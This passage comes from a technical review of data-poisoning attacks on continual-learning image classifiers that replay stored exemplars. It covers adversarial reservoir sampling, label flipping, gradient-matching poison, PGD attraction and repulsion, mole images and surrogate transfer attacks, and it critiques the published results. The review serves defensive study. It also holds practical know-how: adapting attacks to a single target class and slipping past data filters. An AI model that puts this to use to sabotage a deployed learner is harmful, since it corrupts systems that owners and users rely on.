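However, an image that misses selection can remain in the pool and enter the active memory later. In the running example, the pool can hold up to 600 candidates per class after the first task, enough for the entire class, and 60 after the tenth. If the pool were a random subset, it would still hold about three of the attacker's 25 images at the end, while a random memory of 20 would hold about one. The learner doesn't replay an image while it is only a candidate, so poison could lie dormant for several tasks before being replayed.

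Herding also now selects exemplars to match the average of the pool instead of the original training set, and the chosen exemplars always stay in the pool. If the learner kept choosing the same ten poisoned images, their share would grow from 2% of the original 500 images to a sixth of a pool of 60, giving them more influence over the average that determines the next selection. Subedi worked with clean data, so it is unknown whether this outweighs the benefit of a fresh test.

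### An attacker who can see the memory

The odds for random selection apply when the attacker fixes the poison in advance. This is realistic within a task in the running example, because a supplier delivers all 5,000 images before the learner selects any. Between tasks, or in a continuous stream, an attacker who can see the memory could adapt later poison to what the learner has kept.

Ben-Eliezer and Yogev modeled this situation as a game against reservoir sampling. In each round, the adversary submits an item, the sampler updates its memory, and the adversary sees the memory's full contents before choosing the next item. The adversary may have unlimited computing power.

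Let $R$ be a fixed set of possible items, such as all pictures of the target class that carry a wrong label. Write $d_R(X)$ for the share of the stream that belongs to $R$ and $d_R(S)$ for its share of the memory. Ben-Eliezer and Yogev proved that if

$$M \ge \frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2},$$

the two shares differ by $\varepsilon$ or more with probability at most $\delta$, whatever the adversary does.

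Their proof follows the quantity

$$Z_i = \frac{i}{M}\,|R \cap S_i| - |R \cap X_i|,$$

where $X_i$ is the stream after $i$ items and $S_i$ is the memory at that point. The first term estimates from the memory how many items of $R$ have arrived, and the second is the true number. Every new item changes $Z_i$ by zero on average, even if the adversary chose it after inspecting the memory. It follows that the expected number of poisoned exemplars is $M/n$ times the expected number of poisoned items submitted. An attacker limited to 25 poisoned images in the stream of 50,000 therefore cannot raise the expected number of survivors above 1 by watching the memory.

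The bound on deviations from this average is much less useful against a small attack. With 2,000 exemplars and $\delta = 0.05$, it allows the two shares to differ by 6.1 percentage points, or 121 exemplars. An attack with only 25 poisoned images is smaller than this margin, so the bound allows any number of them to be stored. The memory would need about 7.4 million exemplars to reduce the margin to 0.1 points. If the learner keeps a separate reservoir of 20 exemplars for each class, the margin within a class is 61 points.

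Covering several sets at once requires a larger memory. For a family of $|\mathcal{R}|$ sets, the condition becomes

$$M \ge \frac{2\left(\ln|\mathcal{R}| + \ln(2/\delta)\right)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

For the 100 classes of the running example, the theorem guarantees that every class's share of the memory is within 9.1 percentage points of its share of the stream. Each class makes up only 1% of the stream, so the theorem doesn't rule out a class vanishing from the memory, though it doesn't show that an attacker could cause this. Ben-Eliezer and Yogev also showed that a somewhat larger memory stays representative throughout the stream, not only at the end, which matters for a learner that replays examples throughout.

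They found an attack as well, which Woodruff and Zhou (2026) retell in *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms*.

The adversary submits numbers between 0 and 1, starting in the middle of the range. It submits a higher number each time the sampler stores one and a lower number each time the sampler rejects one. The stored items all end up among the smallest in the stream, so the median of the memory, for instance, is far below the median of the stream.

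Ben-Eliezer and Yogev considered the attack theoretical because it needs extremely precise numbers. Images provide a larger set of possible items, since a CIFAR-100 picture has 3,072 values with 256 levels each, which allows $2^{24{,}576}$ different pictures. But the attack only skews the memory with respect to some ordering of the items, and an ordering of pictures may have nothing to do with how a classifier tells them apart.

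Alon, Ben-Eliezer and colleagues (2021) showed in *Adversarial Laws of Large Numbers and Optimal Regret in Online Classification* that a sampler can represent a family of sets faithfully against such an adversary exactly when the family has a finite Littlestone dimension. This dimension measures how hard the sets are to learn when an adversary supplies the examples one at a time. For these families, it replaces $\ln|\mathcal{R}|$ in the required memory size, up to a constant factor, and reservoir sampling achieves the bound.

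All these guarantees are about how faithfully the memory reflects the stream, so a poisoned stream still puts poison in the memory. They don't limit how much harm the stored items do, and they don't extend to herding. They also require the sampler's future random choices to stay secret. Woodruff and Zhou treat an adversary who knows an algorithm's internal randomness as a separate and much stronger case. An attacker who knew the random seed and could control the order of the data might place poison where the learner will accept it. Research code often fixes the seed to make experiments repeatable, as Ariffin and colleagues did, but a deployed learner should not use a seed that outsiders can guess.

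### Writing to the memory directly

An attacker who can write to the memory doesn't need the learner to select the planted sample. In the experiments of Ariffin and colleagues, the attacker writes to the memory again after every task, so it doesn't matter if the learner later removes the sample. Their learner uses a class-balanced form of reservoir sampling, with quotas that don't shrink as new classes arrive.

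If the attacker intruded only once, later cuts could remove the poison, and the selection rule would matter again. Suppose the attacker overwrites one first-task exemplar after the fourth task of the running example. With random discarding, the poisoned exemplar has a 40% chance of remaining in memory after the tenth task, because the quota falls from 50 to 20. Reservoir sampling gives the same chance, because the stream grows from 20,000 items to 50,000.

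In iCaRL the attacker could do much better by overwriting one of the first 20 places in the list. The learner never compares stored exemplars with the class average again, so even an image that herding would not have selected stays in place through the tenth task. Uniform Herding would reconsider the image after the next task. To keep it in memory, the attacker would have to make it resemble the other candidates or alter the pool as well.

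## How the harmful samples are made

A planted sample teaches the model to label images of the target class $c$ as another class $d$. An attacker can mislabel a real image of $c$ as $d$, slightly alter an image of $d$, or select unaltered images of $d$ that the model already confuses with $c$.

These methods act on the model in much the same way. Take an ordinary output layer trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, and let $p_j$ be the probability that the model gives to class $j$ for an image $x$ with label $y$. The gradient for the weight vector of class $j$ is

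$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_j} = \left(p_j - \mathbb{1}[j=y]\right)\varphi(x),$$

where $\mathbb{1}[j=y]$ is 1 if $j$ is the image's label and 0 otherwise. Training moves each weight vector against its gradient. An image labelled $d$ therefore raises the score of $d$ and lowers the scores of all other classes, for every image with similar features. If $\varphi(x)$ resembles the features of class $c$, then images of $c$ lose score for $c$ and gain score for $d$. The output layer receives only the feature vector and the label, so it makes no difference whether the picture really shows $c$.

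### Wrong labels

Label flipping is the simplest method. The attacker needs images of the target class and a label that the current task accepts, but no access to the model.

Liu and Ditzler used label flipping as a benchmark for their own attack, PACOL. They took images from the first of five tasks, gave them random wrong labels and added them to the training data of the last two tasks. The learner used generative replay, which trains on generated imitations of old images. When mislabeled images made up 1% of the data in those two tasks, accuracy on the first task fell from 93.3% to 49.6% on rotated digits, and from 87.1% to 22.9% on digits split into pairs.

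A learner with a memory would also train on genuine exemplars of the target class, which counteract the flipped images. In the running example, a supplier who flips 1% of the fourth task's data adds 50 mislabeled pictures of the target class, while the learner holds 66 or 67 genuine exemplars of that class. During the tenth task, 50 flipped images would outnumber the genuine exemplars by more than two to one.

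iCaRL's loss adds a complication, because it takes its targets for the old classes from the previous network's scores. A picture of $c$ with the new label $d$ therefore raises the output for $d$, but the target for $c$ stays at its old score, which is probably high. The flipped image adds a wrong association without directly erasing the right one. This follows from the algorithm, and none of the studies here measured how much protection it gives.

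Kluss and Bunzel tested wrong labels on learners that store exemplars. Their label-exchange attack gives all the images of one task the label of a later task. When the later class arrives, its real images share a label that the model has already learned for something else.

In tests on handwritten digits, with one digit per task, this attack lowered iCaRL's accuracy on the later digit in all 36 pairs of tasks, by up to 62%. The distance between the two tasks made no clear difference. A related attack keeps the early task's label but replaces its images with those of the later class. It did the most damage when the attacker poisoned the first task, lowering accuracy by 60% when the last digit was the victim. It did less damage when the two tasks were close together.

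Both attacks target a class that the model has yet to learn. To attack an old class, the attacker would have to submit pictures of that class under a new label, as Liu and Ditzler did. The evidence that wrong labels do strong damage therefore comes from two separate cases, an old task in learners without exemplars and a future class in learners with them.

### Flipping every label in the memory

In the label-flipping experiment of Ariffin and colleagues, the attacker relabelled the memory of the intrusion detector instead of its training data. After each task, every exemplar received a different label, drawn at random from the other classes in memory. Only the share of each class that the learner stored varied between the poisoned runs:

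| Share of each class stored | Share of stored labels flipped | Final accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean run | 0% | 99.95% | 0.996 |
| 1% | 100% | 0.53% | 0.207 |
| 5% | 100% | 0.52% | 0.224 |
| 10% | 100% | 0.52% | 0.208 |

Macro-F1 is the average of per-class scores that count both missed cases and false alarms. The share of flipped labels never varies, so the experiment can't show how many wrong labels an attacker would need.

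Judging by the figures that Ariffin and colleagues report, the poisoned model still appears able to fit the current task, although they conclude that it no longer can. The last task supplies 1,181 of the 227,723 test records, so a model that got only those records right would have an accuracy of 0.52%. The detector trained without replay has the same accuracy but a macro-F1 of only 0.0014, about what one would expect if it assigned nearly all traffic to a single class from the last task. A model that recognized both classes of the last task perfectly, and nothing else, would have a macro-F1 of 0.25.

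The poisoned detector comes close to that. It probably learned the newest classes well and gave older traffic the wrong old labels, matching those on the flipped exemplars. Targeting a single class may therefore be easier than the total collapse in accuracy suggests. Ariffin and colleagues did not test this, but an attacker who relabelled only the exemplars of $c$ as $d$ might redirect that class without affecting the others. After the fourth task of the running example, this would mean changing 50 of the 2,000 stored labels.

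### Small changes under a correct label

A flipped label is easy to see, and class-incremental learning restricts which labels a supplier can use. Clean-label poisoning changes the image but keeps its correct label, so there is no flipped label to notice.

PACOL does this by imitating label flipping. Suppose the learner takes one training step on new data that include pictures $X_\tau$ from an old task with flipped labels $Y_\tau^{adv}$. The flipped pictures add the following gradient to the step:

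$$g_{flip} = \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}\left(f(X_\tau;\theta), Y_\tau^{adv}\right)$$

The attacker calculates this gradient but never submits the flipped pictures. Instead, the attacker takes images of the new task, keeps their correct labels $Y_{new}$, and alters the pixels until they produce nearly the same gradient:

$$\min_{X^{adv}} \; \mathrm{dist}\left(\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}\left(f(X^{adv};\theta), Y_{new}\right),\; g_{flip}\right)$$

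If the gradients match closely, a training step on the altered images changes the weights as a step on the flipped images would. Liu and Ditzler measured the difference between the gradients by squared Euclidean distance for digits and by angle for photographs.

The model's weights change throughout training, so a match at one point may not hold at the next. PACOL therefore alternates between improving the images and updating a copy of the model on them. The experiments with generative replay used 15 rounds of 40 steps each and limited the change in any pixel value to 16 on a scale of 0 to 255.

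In the strongest version of the attack, the attacker has the model's weights, the new task's data and the old task's data. Weaker versions use a surrogate model and a separate sample of images from the old task.

The following table gives accuracy on the first task for the learner with generative replay, when 3% of the data in the last two tasks is poison:

| Dataset | Clean | Flipped labels | PACOL with access to the model |
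|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated digits | 93.3% | 22.4% | 84.7% |
| Digits in pairs | 87.1% | 8.9% | 68.0% |
| House numbers in pairs | 71.0% | 20.1% | 65.0% |
| CIFAR-10 in pairs | 78.3% | 71.9% | 76.3% |

PACOL keeps the labels correct, which clearly makes it much less damaging than flipping them. On CIFAR-10, the dataset most like the running example, it lowered accuracy by only two points, and even flipped labels lowered it by little more than six. The clean accuracy of 78.3% is hard to reconcile with a model that must choose among all ten classes, a setting where Umer and Polikar found that generative replay fails even without an attack. The setting may therefore have been easier than class-incremental learning.

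PACOL grew out of an attack that Li and Ditzler presented in 2022 in *Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks Against Continual Learning Neural Networks*. The earlier attack also matches gradients and assumes access to the model's weights. They tested it on EWC, online EWC, and synaptic intelligence (SI). All three penalize changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, and none stores exemplars.

One test had three tasks of ten classes each: digits, clothing and Japanese characters. Poisoning 10% of the data in the second and third tasks lowered EWC's accuracy on the digits from 66.7% to 56.3%, and poisoning 20% lowered it to 50.5%. Flipping 10% of the labels instead lowered it to 4.8%. The published results for EWC and online EWC at 20% poison are identical for all three tasks, including the standard errors, so one set is probably a copying error.

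Liu and Ditzler later ran PACOL on the same kinds of learner with less poison. On rotated digits, 5% poison lowered first-task accuracy from 63.2% to 55.7% for EWC and from 54.5% to 42.4% for SI.

### Sparing everything except the target

Matching the gradient of flipped labels does nothing to protect other classes. Han, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Data Poisoning Attack Aiming the Vulnerability of Continual Learning*, built such protection into the attack's objective. They trained a small network to generate noise for each image of the new task. The network's parameters $\xi$ maximize

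$$\mathcal{L}_{CE}(\text{target task}) - \sum_{i}\mathcal{L}_{KD}(\text{task } i),$$

where $i$ runs over the other earlier tasks. The first term is the victim's error on the target task after training on the noisy images. The second is a distillation loss, which measures how far the victim's outputs on the other tasks have moved from what they were before the attack. The attacker needs the victim's weights and the training data of every task, the most demanding requirement of any attack in this section.

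The tests of EWC and SI, again without stored exemplars, used five tasks. When the pixels were scrambled differently for each task, the attack on the first task lowered EWC's accuracy on that task from 90.3% to 60.1%. No other task lost more than about two points. Random noise of the same strength lowered accuracy on the first task to 86.6%, so most of the damage came from the design of the noise.

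Under EWC, the three bystander tasks lost an average of 7.2 points after the attack without the protective term and 2.0 points with it. They lost an average of 1.3 points when there was no attack.

The attack was much weaker when the digits were grouped in pairs. EWC's accuracy on the first pair fell from 43.2% to 38.3%, compared with 41.3% with random noise, and its accuracy on other pairs rose or fell by several points. Han and colleagues attribute this to shapes that digits share, such as those of 1 and 7. Classes in a real system also share features, so the results on pairs better indicate whether an attacker could target one class alone.

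Both objectives are easy to adapt to a single class. In PACOL, the attacker would compute the reference gradient only from images of $c$, all labelled $d$. In the objective of Han and colleagues, $c$ would replace the target task, and every other class would get its own distillation term. The result closely resembles the formal goal given earlier. The attacker's simulated victim would also need a memory, since genuine exemplars of $c$ contribute gradients that oppose the attack.

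### Attraction and repulsion

Kluss and Bunzel did alter images for learners with a memory. Their method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which changes an image in small steps and keeps it within a fixed distance of the original. The attacker copies the victim's model, trains the copy on the tasks involved and chooses a label $y'$ from a different task than the image. In slightly simplified notation, each step is

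$$x^{(n+1)} = \mathrm{Proj}\left(x^{(n)} - \eta\,\frac{\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x^{(n)}, y')}{\lVert\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x^{(n)}, y')\rVert_2}\right),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\mathrm{Proj}$ returns the image to the permitted distance. The attacker then chooses among the images produced along the way:

$$\text{attraction:}\;\; \tilde{x} = \underset{x^{(n)}}{\operatorname{argmin}}\;\mathcal{L}(x^{(n)}, y') \qquad\qquad \text{repulsion:}\;\; \tilde{x} = \underset{x^{(n)}}{\operatorname{argmax}}\;\mathcal{L}(x^{(n)}, y')$$

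Attraction makes the image look to the model like class $y'$, which blurs the boundary between the two classes. Repulsion is meant to push the image far from $y'$, so that learning it would require a large change in the model's weights, which the learner's protection against forgetting resists. However, the published search step is the same for both and lowers the loss. An attacker who then keeps the image with the highest loss would tend to choose one from early in the search, so it is unclear how far the repulsion images moved from $y'$.

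Each attack has two versions. In the "coincident" version, the attacker alters the victim task's images, and $y'$ is the label of the previous task. In the "preceding" version, the attacker alters the earlier task's images, $y'$ is the label of the next task, and the victim task's data stay clean.

The experiments comprised more than 4,480 runs, which included ten attacked and ten clean runs for each combination. The runs on handwritten digits covered only iCaRL and the two exchange attacks. All six attacks were run on CIFAR-10, with one class per task and the victim always the next task. The table describes what happened to accuracy on the victim class, over eight pairs of tasks per learner:

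| Attack on CIFAR-10 | iCaRL | DER (expandable) | ER-ACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label exchange | Strong fall, with one exception | Fall of up to 40% | Strong fall, with one exception |
| Image exchange | Partial fall | Rise in the first pair, then little change | Partial fall |
| Attraction, coincident | Near zero | Near zero | Near zero |
| Attraction, preceding | Rise in five pairs, fall in three | Little change | Slight fall in five pairs, rise of over 20% in one |
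| Repulsion, coincident | Near zero, with one exception | Near zero, with one exception | Near zero, with one exception |
| Repulsion, preceding | Two clear rises, one clear fall | Fall in four pairs, one strong rise | One strong rise, otherwise little change |

The coincident attacks worked on all three learners. The preceding attacks, which don't alter the victim class's data, were unreliable and sometimes improved performance on the victim class. This suggests that faint changes to one class's images may not reliably damage another class, although in these attacks the learner had not yet learned the victim class when it was poisoned.

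The near-zero results are surprising, because the attacker altered on average fewer than half of the 5,000 images in a task. The rest were clean and correctly labelled, which would normally be enough to learn a class. One possible reason, at least for ER-ACE, is that each task had only one class. ER-ACE compares incoming images only with the classes in the incoming batch, so when the batch has one class, the loss on incoming images is always zero. The model can then learn the class only through replay. Tasks with ten classes, as in the running example, would not have this problem.

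### Harm to classes already learned

These attacks targeted a current or future task, but three kinds of result are relevant to earlier classes. Only the first involves a class whose training data were clean.

- **Coincident attacks.** The task before the victim keeps its clean data. Attraction increased forgetting in iCaRL and ER-ACE in over 60% of the tasks, but not in expandable DER. Repulsion lowered accuracy on the clean earlier class in most cases for iCaRL and ER-ACE.
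- **Image exchange.** Forgetting of the poisoned class rose in all three learners, by up to about 25%. That class had been taught with another class's pictures from the start.
- **Preceding attacks.** The poisoned class itself lost accuracy, by up to 70% with repulsion. Average forgetting after repulsion was below zero, which means that accuracy on the class recovered slightly when the next task arrived.

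The coincident form of attraction most closely matches an attack on one old class. The attacker alters images of a new class so that the model represents them like the previous class, then submits them under the new label. Given the output-layer gradient above, training on these images should make the model more likely to assign the new label to the old class. The harm in iCaRL and ER-ACE fits that explanation. Expandable DER may have avoided this harm because it freezes its old feature extractors, although its output layer still trains on the poison.

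Kluss and Bunzel report how often performance on the older class fell but not by how much on average, and they measured it only right after the poisoned task. The model also became almost unable to recognize the new class, which its owner would notice at once. A covert attacker would have to alter far fewer images and hope to keep some of the effect on the older class.

### Unaltered images that confuse the model

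The third method changes neither images nor labels. Wisdom, Gokhale and colleagues (2023), in *Mole Recruitment*, select genuine images of one class that a classifier finds most similar to another. They call these images moles. In the notation used here, the best mole for an attack on class $c$ is

$$m^* = \underset{x \in X_d}{\operatorname{argmax}}\; P(c \mid x),$$

where $X_d$ is the set of images of class $d$. To turn cars into trucks, for example, the attacker collects the trucks to which the model gives the highest probability of being a car. The label "truck" is right, but training on these pictures moves the boundary so that the model starts to call real cars trucks.

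Wisdom and colleagues first tested this on ordinary classifiers already trained on all their classes at once. They took the 100 strongest moles from one class, added 100 random images from each of the other classes, and trained the classifier further on this set. On CIFAR-10, the moles made up 0.2% of the available training images. They tried every ordered pair of classes and averaged the results over 50 trials.

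| CIFAR-10 model | Largest drop for an attacked class | Average drop over all pairs | Largest drop in total accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 55.1 points | 2.7 points | 5.2 points |
| ResNet-50 | 55.2 points | 5.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Vision Transformer | 42.8 points | 12.8 points | 12.2 points |

(The discussion of the results gives 51.6 instead of 55.1 for ResNet-18.)

The gap between the largest and the average drop shows how much the attack depends on the choice of classes. It worked best on pairs that people might also confuse, such as cars and trucks or dogs and cats, and failed on pairs such as frogs and horses. The damage usually peaked at a few hundred moles, after which the attacker had to include less confusing images.

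The attack also worked in continual learning, where the attacker adds moles to the data of a new task to damage classes from earlier tasks. Wisdom and colleagues used a version that does not depend on the victim's model, in which an outside model, such as the image-and-text model CLIP, can rank the candidates. The attacked classes lost up to 48% of their accuracy in learners without replay and up to 21% in learners with replay. These are relative losses, so a 21% loss would take a class from 40% accuracy to about 32%. Replay therefore seems to reduce the damage but not prevent it.

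This experiment is the closest in this section to an attack on a single old class in a learner with a memory. It does not show that the moles themselves entered the memory and did further harm when replayed. Moles probably lie at the edge of their own class, where herding may not select them.

A supplier would also need many candidate images to reproduce the tests on ordinary classifiers, where the moles were the only images of class $d$ in the further training. In the running example, a supplier who provides all 500 images of a new class could use only moles. But the 100 moles in the tests were the top 2% of 5,000 images, so finding 500 equally confusing images would take about 25,000 candidates. Mixing in ordinary images would reduce this number, but would probably weaken the effect by showing the model what typical members of $d$ look like.

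### Which method suits an attack on one class?

| | Knowledge needed | What an inspector might notice | Fit with an attack on one old class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | Images of the target class, or write access to the memory | The picture does not match its label | Direct, with a chosen destination label |
| Altered images | The model or a surrogate, and images or at least a label of the target | Faint noise, if anything | Good in principle, but tested mainly on whole tasks and future classes |
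| Natural moles | A classifier that can score both classes, and many images to choose from | An odd selection of genuine images | Direct, but only for classes that look alike |

Wrong labels do the most damage per poisoned image and require the least knowledge from the attacker, but they are also the easiest to find if someone checks the data. Liu and Ditzler tested a filter that discards the 5% of images farthest from their class average. On two classes of handwritten digits, it removed 98.5% of the mislabeled images but 7.8% of PACOL's poisoned images, only slightly more than the roughly 5% that discarding images at random would remove.

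Images that look normal to a person can still stand out statistically. On a subset of CIFAR-10, a different filter removed 57.7% of PACOL's images when applied to the network's features. This filter was a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around normal data. Kluss and Bunzel describe their altered images as difficult for a person to recognize but did not test this with observers. They allowed a total change of 6, measured as Euclidean distance. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this equals changing every value in a CIFAR-10 picture by about 28 on a scale of 0 to 255. PACOL's limit in the CIFAR-10 tests was 16 on that scale.

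Moles would pass any check of individual labels, since their images are unaltered and their labels are correct. An inspector would have to check whether the images of a class are a fair sample of it, which is harder when the class is new and there is nothing to compare them with.

The methods also differ in the destination labels they allow. With flipped labels and moles, the destination must, as usual, be one of the current task's classes. Gradient matching could in theory use any class, because the wrong label appears only in the attacker's own calculation. In practice, a close match would be difficult for an old $d$. Every correctly labelled image of a new class lowers the output-layer score of every class but its own, including $d$, whereas the attacker needs to raise $d$'s score. An attacker who wants an old destination class would probably do better to write to the memory, where both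 labels already exist.

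## Poisoning stored examples without access to the model or its data

Most attacks that alter images need the victim's weights, or a stand-in trained on similar data. Perla and colleagues tried to design an attack that needs neither. Their attacker has no images from the victim's dataset, sees only the labels that the victim model predicts, and cannot query the model interactively. The attacker trains a surrogate model on other images and uses it to make poison aimed at the victim's stored exemplars.

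### How an attack transfers between models

An adversarial example is an image with a small alteration that makes a model misclassify it. One common way to make one, called MI-FGSM, repeatedly changes the pixels in the direction that raises the model's loss on the image's true label $y$:

$$g_{t+1} = \beta g_t + \frac{\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x_t, y)}{\lVert \nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x_t, y) \rVert_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})$$

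Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\beta$ sets how much of the earlier gradients to carry over. This carry-over, called momentum, keeps the search from fitting one model's quirks too closely. The attacker also caps the total change so that the image still looks normal.

Computing the gradient requires a model's weights, but the attacker can use a model other than the victim's. Separately trained image models often rely on similar patterns, so an alteration that fools one may fool another, an effect called transfer.

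Transfer is harder for poisoning than for an ordinary adversarial attack, because the altered image has to affect the victim's training and, through it, the victim's answers on other images. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, a benchmark from 2020, found that this often fails. Three of the four attacks it compared did much worse when the victim's architecture differed from the one used to make the poison. The fourth showed no such drop only because its standard test already used two different architectures.

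Adversarial examples may not be harmful as exemplars. Training on them with their correct labels is a well-known defence, because it can teach a model to ignore such alterations. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether storing them in memory does harm.

### The experiment

The victims learned CIFAR-100 in ten tasks of ten classes, as in the running example. In the main setup, which this section calls "separate data", the surrogate learned from ImageNet classes relevant to each of the victims' tasks. In the comparison setup, "shared data", the surrogate learned from CIFAR-100, as the victims did.

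Even with separate data, the attacker must know roughly which classes each task contains in order to choose relevant ImageNet classes for that task.

The surrogates were four standard image networks: ResNet18, VGG19, DenseNet121 and EfficientNet. With each of them, Perla and colleagues made the alterations in five ways:

| Method | How it alters the image |
|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | Gradient steps with momentum, as above |
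| TI-MI-FGSM | The same, with gradients that allow for small shifts of the image |
| DST-TI-FGSM | Combines several kinds of image augmentation when computing the gradient |
| ILA | Starts from an existing adversarial example and strengthens its effect on a middle layer of the network |
| FIA | Disrupts the features that matter most to the surrogate's decision |

The victims were six learners. Three of them are familiar: iCaRL, expandable DER and plain Replay, for which the supplement cites a survey by Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2023), *Class-Incremental Learning*. The remaining three work as follows:

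- MEMO resembles expandable DER but is more economical. The tasks share the early layers of the network, and each task adds its own copy of only the last layers.
- FOSTER adds a new feature extractor to correct the old model's errors, then compresses the enlarged model back into a single network by distillation.
- WA, short for weight aligning, trains with distillation and then corrects the output layer's preference for new classes. It multiplies the weight vectors of the new classes by the average length of the old classes' vectors divided by the average length of the new ones.

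Two datasets, six learners, four surrogates and five methods give 240 combinations. For each, Perla and colleagues report a "forgetting" value and a transfer rate. Forgetting is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\mathrm{Acc}_i^{\text{initial}} - \mathrm{Acc}_i^{\text{final}}\right),$$

where $N$ is the number of tasks. The transfer rate is the share of adversarial examples to which the victim gives any label other than the correct one. The attacker wants both to be high.

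### How the six learners fared

Each average in the table covers the 20 combinations of surrogate and method for one learner. The learners appear in order of forgetting with separate data.

| Learner | Forgetting, separate data (range) | Forgetting, separate data (average) | Forgetting, shared data (average) | Transfer rate, separate data (average) | Transfer rate, shared data (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
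| Replay | 5.5 to 15.2 | 9.0 | 7.8 | 53.8% | 55.2% |
| DER (expandable) | 4.9 to 11.7 | 7.7 | 7.9 | 48.1% | 45.6% |
| MEMO | 3.4 to 9.3 | 7.0 | 5.7 | 47.8% | 50.2% |
| iCaRL | 0.5 to 6.8 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 53.2% | 53.9% |
| FOSTER | −1.2 to 3.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 50.5% | 47.9% |
| WA | −5.3 to 0.03 | −3.0 | −3.5 | 23.4% | 25.6% |

(The average for MEMO with shared data leaves out a transfer rate of 849.03%, presumably a misprint for 49.03%.)

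With separate data, 44% to 62% of the adversarial examples fooled each learner other than WA, except in one MEMO result, where the rate was 30%. Only 22% to 25% fooled WA.

Perla and colleagues call MEMO, expandable DER and Replay highly vulnerable. They say iCaRL, WA and FOSTER are resistant in early tasks but also succumb in later ones. The forgetting values do fall into these two groups.

Distillation could explain the split. Replay, expandable DER and MEMO learn old classes directly from the exemplars' labels. The other three are also trained to reproduce the outputs of an earlier model, which may partly counteract the effect of a poisoned exemplar. But distillation also reduces ordinary forgetting, so the same order might appear without poisoning. Perla and colleagues did not test this explanation.

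Adversarial examples fooled iCaRL more often than expandable DER, yet iCaRL's forgetting value was about a third as large. The transfer rate, which measures how often adversarial examples fool a model at test time, is evidently a poor guide to how much damage poisoning the model's memory does.

The surrogate made little difference on average. With separate data, mean forgetting across all learners and methods ranged from 3.8 with DenseNet121 to 4.3 with EfficientNet. The perturbation method mattered slightly more, and DST-TI-FGSM gave the highest average in both setups.

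Individual results vary much more than these averages. Against Replay, MI-FGSM gave a forgetting value of 13.0 with EfficientNet and 7.1 with VGG19, while DST-TI-FGSM gave 8.3 with EfficientNet and 15.2 with VGG19. These differences may be due to chance, because the tables give only one value for each combination and no measure of variation between repeated runs.

### Did separate data make the attack stronger?

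Perla and colleagues conclude that a surrogate trained on separate data exposes a learner's weaknesses better than one trained on the learner's own data. This would be surprising, since a surrogate trained on the same data should resemble the learner more closely. It would also mean that an attacker loses nothing by having no access to the learner's data.

One of their reasons is that negative forgetting values are more common with shared data, but only by one value (29 of 120, compared with 28 of 120 with separate data).

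The sizes of the values support the claim better. Average forgetting over all 120 combinations was 4.0 with separate data and 3.5 with shared data, and forgetting was higher with separate data in 78 of the 120 matched pairs. Most of the difference comes from Replay and MEMO, though, and expandable DER showed slightly more forgetting with shared data. Perla and colleagues emphasize iCaRL, WA and FOSTER, which they say resisted the shared-data attack much better than the separate-data attack, but the averages for these three differ by less than half a point between the setups.

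Transfer rates do not support the claim that separate data did more harm. They averaged 46.1% with separate data and 46.4% with shared data, so better transfer was not the reason for any greater harm.

Part of the damage may come from replacing good exemplars with images from a different source. If the poison consisted of altered ImageNet pictures, they would have differed from the CIFAR-100 photographs in style and framing as well as in the added noise, and could have been poor rehearsal examples for an old class even without alteration. Altered CIFAR-100 images would still contain much of the information the victim model needs to retain that class. Storing the same ImageNet pictures unaltered could separate the effect of the noise from the effect of losing good exemplars, but the supplement doesn't include this control.

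The safest reading is that separate data worked about as well as shared data. That is still useful to an attacker if the attack itself works.

### What the transfer rate counts

The transfer rate counts every wrong answer, so it greatly overstates success for an attacker who wants a particular destination label. If half of the adversarial examples received wrong labels, spread evenly over the other 99 classes, each of those classes would get about 0.5% of the examples. Real errors cluster on similar classes, but the rate doesn't show which ones.

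The transfer rate also includes images that the victim would have misclassified anyway. In the clean results quoted at the start of this report, iCaRL misclassified about 58% of ordinary test images after the tenth task, and expandable DER about 35%. Those experiments may have used different settings, but iCaRL's average transfer rate of 53% is still hard to interpret without its error rate on the same images before alteration.

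WA's low rate is puzzling for the same reason. An error rate of 23% on altered images would be lower than expandable DER's error rate on clean ones. WA may have already learned the examples' labels because they were in the memory when it was tested on them. Or the rate may cover early stages, when there were fewer classes to confuse. The supplement does not specify the stage at which the rate was measured, so WA's apparent resistance to adversarial examples should not be given much weight until that is known.

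### What the forgetting values measure

The forgetting values measure ordinary forgetting under attack if "initial accuracy" means a task's accuracy just after the learner has learned it, or the damage done by the attack if it means the accuracy without poison. Perla and colleagues define it only as the initial accuracy of each task, but they also say that forgetting shows how far performance has fallen from "the original test accuracy", which favours the second reading.

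The size of the values also suggests that they don't measure ordinary forgetting. Subedi measured 24.87 points of forgetting for iCaRL without an attack, averaged over the old tasks only. Including the last task, which has had no time to be forgotten, would reduce the figure to about 22.4. (Subedi measured forgetting from each task's best accuracy, but measuring from the accuracy just after learning gave the same result for iCaRL.) The highest value for poisoned iCaRL with separate data is 6.8. If this were ordinary forgetting, the poisoned learner would have forgotten less than a third as much as a clean one.

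The negative values are also easier, though still not easy, to explain on the second reading. If they measure ordinary forgetting, they would mean that WA ended up better at its old tasks than when it first learned them. *CLIMB* (2026) does report negative forgetting, from −1.9 to −5.6, for six learners on CIFAR-100, but those learners are self-supervised. They learn features without labels, and their forgetting is negative because their features for old tasks kept improving. WA is a classifier that has to choose among ten classes after the first task and among 100 after the last, so its accuracy on the first task would have to rise while the number of possible wrong answers grew elevenfold.

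If initial accuracy means accuracy without poison, a value of −3 means the poisoned model was three points more accurate than the clean one. The poisoned model is unlikely to have done better by chance in 37 of WA's 40 combinations, unless Perla and colleagues compared all of them with the same clean run and that run happened to have low accuracy. The altered images might also have improved accuracy, as extra variety in training sometimes does.

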